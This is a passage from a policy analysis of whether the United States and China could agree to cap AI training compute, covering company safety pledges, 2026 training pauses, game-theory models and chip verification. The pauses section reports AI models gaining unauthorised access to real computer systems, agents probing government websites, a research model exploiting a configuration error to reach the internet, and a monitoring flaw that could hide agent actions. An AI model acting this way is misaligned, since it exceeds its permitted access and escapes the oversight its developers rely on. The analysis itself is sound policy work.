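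Such a promise could stop a training run, but each company decides for itself when the risk is too high. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, so outsiders could read what each company had promised but couldn't see whether it was keeping the promise.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared them with the pledge signed in Seoul and found similar and sometimes identical wording. In both, companies promise to try to make their own models misbehave before others do, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal safety teams. Only one of the seventeen, evidently Zhipu, had also signed in Seoul. Singer mentions no limit on compute in either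 pledge.

The Seoul and Chinese pledges differ most on red lines. The Seoul pledge is mainly about identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do when a model reaches them. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and infrastructure and on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

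This omission may reflect the government's views as well as the companies'. The industry alliance behind the pledge takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the alliance's pledges are still a guide to future policy, the 2024 text suggests there will be rules on testing and disclosure but gives little sign of a limit on development.

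### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise than either group. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pausing development if the safeguards were not ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

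Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but no developer gains by holding back alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

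Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected rivalry to make the promise harmful. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it had never had to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

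Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will try to meet the stricter industry standard where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The company has replaced a promise to stop even if others did not with a promise to hold back if others do. Under a cap, two governments would have to offer each other something close to this second promise.

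### The pauses of 2026

All the main pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. RL can teach a model to pursue a goal in ways its developers never intended, and agents that can write code and reach the internet may do real damage while still in training.

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of the most dangerous class of cyberattack. Its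 largest planned RL run was still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the two companies as diverging while both prepared to sell shares to the public. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks that a model trains on, for several weeks. That pause was probably under way when Anthropic said that no pause was necessary, so outsiders comparing the two companies in mid-August had incomplete information.

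Anthropic paused reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests of unreleased models after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing, and after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests. By 31 August, the outside cyber tests and most of the paused reinforcement learning had resumed.

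OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dated the decision to Friday 25 September and connected it with agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start at 20 September, five days before the date in the Associated Press report.

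| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run was on hold for longer | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible cyber abilities | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments; some cyber tests | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Anthropic's own account; METR to review the incidents |
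| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI's own account |

OpenAI did not announce the end of the September pause until 23 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Training had restarted 22 days earlier without the public knowing. In that time, OpenAI could have used all its chips to complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's, and a rival that relied on its announcements would not have noticed.

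METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, and examine how the company monitors its agents. The two researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. They reviewed the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July, which could not confirm that training had stopped.

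According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied the researchers, who used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and a government would worry more if the inspectors worked for a rival state.

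Two other interruptions at Anthropic fit the pattern less well. In April, before any of the summer's incidents, it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In November, Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so this delay comes closer than the others to a limit on training compute, though it doesn't limit the size of the run.

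OpenAI also accepted a cost that outlasts its pauses. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. For work that runs all year, the extra computing equals about 73 days of the original work:

0.20 × 365 = 73

That is more than OpenAI's two pauses combined, which lasted about 25 days in total. Companies seem willing to spend resources on safeguards that they control and that let training continue.

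### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company will:

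- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking
- give an internal team the power to check those controls
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work

The accord sets no limit on compute and never requires a company to stop training. One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that a cap would make less useful. The document is a single page, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), so a breach today would at most embarrass a company. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

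The auditing clause goes furthest, because outside evaluators could eventually learn to check a limit on training too. But according to Kumari in *US AI accord*, the signatories did not name a common auditor or testing method and agreed only to meet regularly to set standards. Five weeks later, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, still asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

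Trump's main step since then has been to create the Super Intelligence Force, a federal group he announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead, so it is unlikely to propose limits on training.

### Whether governments would behave the same way

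The companies' record suggests that a developer will pause for a few weeks after a serious incident but will not keep a commitment to stop alone while its rivals advance. Bessent made nearly the same argument as Anthropic when he said the United States could not pause because China would not. If governments behave as the companies have, the United States and China might each halt some training after a disaster and resume soon afterwards, but a lasting unilateral cap would fail.

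The short pauses are the weaker of the two grounds for that inference. OpenAI gave up little by pausing, because its two pauses together lasted about an eighth of the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models, and much of its other work continued. It was also clear that the pauses would end when engineers had repaired the faults, whereas a compute cap could last for decades, with no similar repair to end it.

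OpenAI also had reasons to stop that would affect a government less directly. Its own models had done the damage, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. A president can't lose his experts to a competitor as easily. He can lose votes, though, and Trump's tone on guardrails softened only after the midterms.

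Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence, but it is evidence against unilateral limits and shows little about mutual ones. The company still offers to hold back if it can be confident that others will, and it wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development. This position requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds the mechanism, but a company that objected to slowing down under any circumstances would have no reason to ask for one.

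Governments are better placed than companies to enforce limits. A company has several strong competitors and cannot force any of them to comply, whereas the United States and China together have authority over most frontier developers and can punish violators. But nobody has comparable authority over the two governments. They would also see losing a lead as a military danger, so they might abandon a limit sooner than a company would if they suspected the other side of breaking it.

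Governments do not keep unilateral promises for longer than companies do. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its policy after 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's order on reporting large training runs lasted.

OpenAI still promises to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it described the first pause as an example of that commitment. But OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, and in August it was rewriting the framework it uses to judge. Vagueness makes such promises easy to keep, but it also means that a rival cannot rely on them. A compute cap would be as exact as the promise Anthropic gave up, so each side would need proof that the other was also holding back, which Anthropic never had.

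All these pauses were at American companies, so they are poor evidence about Chinese ones. The delays reported at Zhipu in November came from a chip shortage, not a safety decision. A voluntary pause by a Chinese lab would also be harder to interpret than an American one, because Beijing could have ordered it privately. This might not matter much for a compute cap, since Washington would need to know whether the training had stopped, regardless of who decided to stop it.

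## Models of when rivals would accept a limit

Anthropic's offer to hold back if others do raises a familiar problem in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theory model can show which beliefs would make a compute cap attractive to both governments, and which designs would suit only one. It can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because its builder has to make up the payoffs.

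### The belief that changes the game

Suppose each government chooses once between keeping to a cap ("restrain") and training above it ("race"). In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

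In a prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) predicted that states would end up in this game once they saw a clear engineering path to AGI, because each would reason that if it could sprint, so could the other.

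Now suppose that a race by either country has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster for both, and that each values the disaster at −15. Racing alone then pays:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−15) = 1

The other payoffs change in the same way, except for mutual restraint, which carries no such risk:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| **US races** | 1, −3 | −2.2, −2.2 |

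Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (3 versus 1), but racing is still the best reply to racing (−2.2 versus −3). If p is the probability of disaster, racing alone has a payoff of 5 − 20p, which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 10%. With these payoffs, a government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it puts the risk at 5% and a stag hunt if it puts the risk at 20%.

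The cap holds only if both governments believe the risk is high enough. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing still gets a payoff of 4 by racing alone, so it will break the cap. Washington can foresee this, so it races too. The two presidents' public statements don't suggest a shared belief, since Xi speaks of loss of control while Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

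Even in a stag hunt, each side needs some confidence in the other. At a 20% risk of disaster, restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least 29% likely to restrain itself. At a 12% risk, that threshold rises to 69%. Governments that are more afraid of AI could therefore accept weaker proof that the other was complying.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. People favour racing because they expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system this powerful would also give the side that was behind a reason to attack before it was finished, make a loss of control far worse, and give the few people who ran it enough power to overthrow their own government.

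One paper assigns each side a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. Its table seems to swap the payoffs for the outcomes where only one side races, because it makes restraint the better choice even against a rival who races, which contradicts the paper's text. With the error corrected, a state should restrain itself if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. That threshold is low because the paper set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10, so it isn't evidence that trust would be easy to establish.

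Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could fear superintelligence and still build it. If Washington saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China would build one if America didn't, and considered the two outcomes equally bad, it would build. An agreement that cut its estimate for China to 5% would reverse the decision, even if it still saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system.

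### Catching a cheat in time

A cap would last for years, so each side could punish the other for cheating. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma again: 5 per period for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. Each side restrains until it catches the other, then races for good. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's. If discovery takes k periods, restraint holds when:

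3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.5

The discount factor δ must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four. In both cases, a payoff at the time of discovery must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

A government may have a low discount factor because it is impatient or because it thinks the agreement may collapse anyway, for instance if the next American president drops it. If Beijing sees a 20% chance of collapse in each period, δ can be no higher than 0.8. Restraint is then sustainable with a delay of three periods (0.8³ = 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

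Cheating on an AI limit is more tempting than this calculation suggests, because the cheater keeps the trained model after the rival discovers it. If the cheater therefore gets 2 per period after discovery instead of 1, δ must be at least 0.67 for the limit to hold when discovery takes one period, and at least 0.90 when it takes four. If one secret training run could win the whole contest, the rival would have no later period in which to punish the cheater, so repetition would not help.

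*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that choose when to deploy AGI. In a "suicide region", competition pushes them to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the model, verification slows the race while the technology is under development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side could break out and finish first. A cap might therefore be most fragile when the forbidden system is nearly within reach.

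### Who gives up what

The model so far assumes that the two countries are identical, but the United States has more compute. If IFP's 16-to-1 estimate for the top labs also held nationally, the United States would have 16 units of compute and China would have one.

| Design | United States | China | Ratio | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 | Both give up growth |
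| Cut by half | 8 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 | The US loses 8 units, China half a unit |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | The US loses 15 units, China none |

The United States should prefer the freeze, which protects its lead and leaves every existing chip running. China should prefer the equal ceiling. A proportional cut removes the same share of each country's compute, so a negotiator could present it as fair, but it would leave China as far behind as before. Its main advantage is that both sides would need longer to complete a forbidden training run.

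NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which puts him on the side of the freeze or something even more favourable to America. García Herrero argues in The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Beijing will refuse a mutual slowdown because it would fix the American lead in place just as China's models are catching up and its power grid is growing much faster than America's.

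Her argument works better for the 2030s than for the next year or two. The United States is producing at least 43 times as much AI computing power as Huawei, so the ratio for new chips is more unequal than 16 to 1. Unless Chinese companies can buy, rent or smuggle enough to make up the difference, the gap in compute will probably widen, and a freeze today would give China a better ratio than a freeze next year.

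The date matters for another reason. The 16 to 1 ratio includes chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. If the American rule of November 2026 cut off all of it, China's one unit would shrink to 0.6:

16 ÷ 0.6 = 27

A freeze that took effect afterwards would fix the ratio at about 27 to 1. Beijing would want the baseline set before the rule took effect and Washington would want it set later, so they could disagree about the date even if both favored a freeze.

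A cap on single training runs, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, avoids much of this, because both countries face the same limit and keep all their chips. The United States could no longer use its advantage in chips for the largest runs, but it could still use it to serve customers and run experiments.

A limit on training compute would still leave China worse off if the agreement collapsed, because American labs could complete in one week a forbidden run that would take Chinese labs sixteen weeks. Beijing therefore has a reason to ask for a limit on chips as well. Washington would probably resist, because its larger stock of chips would protect it if China cheated.

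### What the race models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Their players are teams that can give up safety for speed. The winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting what it gives up for safety. The less safety the winner keeps, the more likely a disaster is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this model, knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows roughly how much safety to drop to win. If no limit were in force, inspectors who reported how close each country was could have the same effect.

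Roussel and colleagues drop the 2016 model's assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hostile rival. In their model, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if the other wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C has no upper limit. A winner that paused is completely safe, while one that raced has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, so its safety level, s, is 0.85.

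If the other side pauses, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (probability that the rival wins if both pause) − 1

B is the boost from racing, (1 − s) ÷ σ, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Take W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ = 0.1. For two equal states:

6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6

In this model, each state will join a mutual pause if it thinks a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while the other races only if it thinks a disaster would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these values the states are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, because a state that doubts whether racing will bring victory has less reason to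 race.

The results change when one state is ahead. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both pause, it will join a mutual pause however mild the disaster, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard will join only if the disaster is severe enough, with C at least 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses even though the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

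If the United States is the front-runner, this is nearly the opposite of what the two governments say in public. Trump has rejected a slowdown more firmly than Xi has. Perhaps he puts C close to zero, or perhaps he thinks America's lead is too small to rely on. The model may also be wrong about what the front-runner would lose by pausing.

In this model, somebody still builds superintelligence after a pause and collects the prize, but more safely, so the front-runner can accept a delay. A compute cap lasting decades would take the prize away from both sides, and the front-runner would lose the most. The model therefore supports a temporary pause like the one in *Plan A* much more than a lasting ban like MIRI's.

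Roussel and colleagues took the 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers and admit that such estimates are very uncertain. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the group released the paper without peer review. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. One of their main examples is Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before they wrote.

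Treating each country as a single player is another simplification. Companies build the AI models, and an American president has elections to think about, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defends a focus on the US government because the government may buy powerful AI from companies or become more closely involved with them. The government had already awarded military AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Washington is therefore an important player, but its goals may differ from the companies'. RAND researchers led by Lisa Abraham have built a model that also includes what a country earns from AI during the race, and companies would resist giving up those earnings.

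### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. It starts from the view that states compete to preserve their relative power because nobody else will guarantee their security. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

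In the prisoner's dilemma above, let m be the chance that sabotage succeeds and reduces the racer's payoff from 5 to 1. Racing alone then pays:

5 × (1 − m) + 1 × m = 5 − 4m

Racing is no better than restraint once m reaches 50%. But m is the chance that the rival notices the project, is willing to attack it and succeeds. If each of these steps is 80% likely, m is 51%, just above the threshold. If each is 70% likely, m is 34%, and racing is the better choice.

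Sabotage would have one advantage for China, the weaker side, because it would not need 16 times as many chips to disable an American data centre. A country that could not win the race might still be able to stop its rival from winning, which could make Washington more willing to discuss a formal limit.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would carry out the threat. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They accept that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

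Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also consider the threat weak as it stands in their reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of MIRI set out changes the scheme would need before it could deter anyone. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful because a dangerous training run, unlike a missile launch, is easy to mistake for a permitted one. A state could therefore attack by mistake, or wait too long because it was unsure.

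Deterrence of this kind needs some of the same things as a cap, most importantly agreement on which projects go too far and a way to detect them in advance. A treaty could provide both. But it would probably also require a register of data centres, which each side could use to locate targets.

Simulation games offer a little evidence on whether the side that is behind would attack. In the best-known one, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies as AI advances over several rounds. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described its results in 2024, based on the impressions of people who had run 43 games over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, runners-up in the game regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that a state behind in the race would feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected its independence once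 a rival deployed very powerful AI.

The players also often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. This is roughly what the stag hunt predicts, but the evidence is weak. Players lose nothing when a simulated war breaks out, and they know that the game is about dangerous AI. The organisers also decided how useful an attack would be. No one seems to have used a game to test whether players would accept a compute cap, or to compare the same teams with and without inspectors.

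Katzke and Futerman argue that any country hoping to win in secret faces a dilemma. If China can steal American research, the United States gains little by racing. If it can't, China has more reason to attack. A race would stay peaceful only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close the Americans were, or thought it might win. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

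### Trading the brake for a deal

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, rely on a different threat, that the United States could throttle China's AI progress. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to do this, and to offer to give up the throttling in exchange for pacing by both sides.

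They had argued in an earlier Lawfare essay that if one country achieved unassailable military dominance through AI, coming second could mean annihilation in a war. On that view, no amount of trade or technology would persuade Beijing to accept a freeze at 16 to 1, but it might accept an equal cap on training runs or a freeze that let it catch up over time.

A threat to throttle works by making the race worse for China. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 30% chance of winning the race, worth 5, and otherwise gets 1:

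0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

China would refuse a deal worth 2. If American throttling cut its chance of winning to 10%, the race would be worth only 1.4 to China, and it should accept the same deal. This works only if signing would end the throttling, and Washington has not offered to lift its chip controls in exchange for a deal.

Whether Washington can apply enough pressure is uncertain. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. But China can apply pressure too, by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings also told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If Beijing responded to tighter controls by cutting off these supplies, the race would get worse for both sides. That might lead them to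 negotiate, or it might start a trade war in which neither wanted to be seen backing down.

Pressure could make a cap more valuable to China but also weaken the trust that a stag hunt requires, by making China less confident that America would keep to the cap.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

All these arguments are based on the assumption that slowing down alone puts a country at a disadvantage. A ChinaTalk writer challenged this in December 2026, estimating that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. If so, China's speed depends partly on America's, and an American slowdown would slow China too.

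IFP judged, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American compute should give. ChinaTalk's writer would add other ways that Chinese labs gain from following American ones. They can copy methods that American labs have already proved, hear about ideas from researchers, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training tasks far more cheaply.

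Compute also matters less than one might expect, because each further gain in capability requires multiplying the compute used. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead is about three and a quarter months per doubling. If American labs halved the compute they use to develop models, the part of their lead that rests on compute would fall to just under ten months. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, which would reduce that part of the lead to a little over seven months. Drafting would reduce these figures further, perhaps by half.

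ChinaTalk's writer concludes that such restrictions would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, so Washington could regulate without an agreement with China. Lifland and colleagues had made a similar argument for starting with domestic regulation. Delaying the release of new models might reduce the lead even less. If American labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer to learn from it. But that isn't pacing, because the American labs would keep improving their models in private.

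The main objection is that distillation matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the primary driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill*, written after visits to most of China's leading labs, questions the habit of accusing a whole country of something that Anthropic had documented at three labs.

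Part of the disagreement is about what "distillation" means. People now use the term for almost any training on a stronger model's outputs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, while the original 2015 technique trained one model to match another's probabilities. Distillation seems to explain more of China's progress when it is defined more loosely.

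These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models, which brings the American lead to about nine months. If compute alone would give the United States a 13-month lead, drafting shortens it by only four months rather than six and a half, and an American slowdown would slow China less.

American labs are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a customer who uses it to write software can still see each action it takes. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. If the defences work, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on how fast American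 labs advance.

Another objection is that Chinese labs get more out of each chip. An article in ChinaTalk rejects this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that labs with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better algorithms. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese improvements also spread to American labs.

Even if ChinaTalk's writer is right, the conclusion doesn't extend to a fixed American cap. A company that gives up half its compute can still grow from there, whereas one that may not exceed a set number of FLOP stays where it is. If Chinese training compute grew fivefold a year, the historical rate for frontier models, a 16-fold gap would close in about 21 months:

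log 16 ÷ log 5 = 1.72 years

China's shortage of chips would probably slow this, and its labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. But an American cap meant to last for decades would eventually require an agreement with China.

An American slowdown could also make China less willing to sign, because China would already enjoy a safer world and a smaller gap with the United States without promising anything, much like the laggard in the subversion case. Washington could limit this problem by slowing down for a fixed period and extending the slowdown only if China joined. To avoid resuming the race needlessly, it would then need to find out whether China had really slowed.

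## Whether a compute cap could be verified

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October 2026 and told the public 22 days later. A government that had accepted a compute cap would need a faster and more reliable way to learn what its rival was doing. Whether it could get one depends mostly on how low the cap is. With today's methods, China and the United States could probably detect a forbidden run that used 100,000 chips for months. They probably couldn't rule out one that used 1,000 chips for a little over three weeks, which would be enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

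Much of the later work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and developers keep records that let an inspector retrace how training produced it. Governments also track chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a country could cheat, by doing undeclared work on declared clusters or by using undeclared clusters.

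*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals by three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring declared ones and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on monitoring declared chips and give less attention to finding hidden ones, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to fail first.

### Where the chips are

A register of new chips starts at the factory, where the manufacturer records each chip. Every later owner confirms receiving it as it is tested, packaged and installed in a declared data centre. Inspectors then compare the factory's output with the declared stock. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because only a handful of plants make the essential parts and nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

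That reasoning applies better to TSMC than to Huawei. Inspectors would also have to enter the Chinese plants that Beijing is building to escape American pressure, and Beijing may be less willing to show Americans those plants than almost any other industrial site.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest could be traced with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located only 15% of the chips.

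China's first declaration would be especially awkward. To be complete, it would have to include the smuggled chips, so Beijing would be admitting to the smuggling. And because the number of smuggled chips is very uncertain, Washington couldn't tell a complete list from one that left out several hundred thousand chips.

Once a chip is on the register, a location check can show that it hasn't moved far. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds sets a maximum distance:

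200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A location check times a chip's replies to a server. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the check can confirm that the chip is still in roughly the right region. It cannot show which building the chip is in or what it is doing. By late 2025, Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips. The check does not work on chips that lack such software or whose owners refuse to use it.

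### What the declared chips are doing

Training a model and running one for customers both consist of basic arithmetic, so examining the chips reveals little about which they are being used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspectors, arguing that they could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide if they worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the equipment. This is plausible if a company is cheating on its own, since a large run involves many people and one of them may talk. But if the state ordered the run, the staff would have much more to fear from talking.

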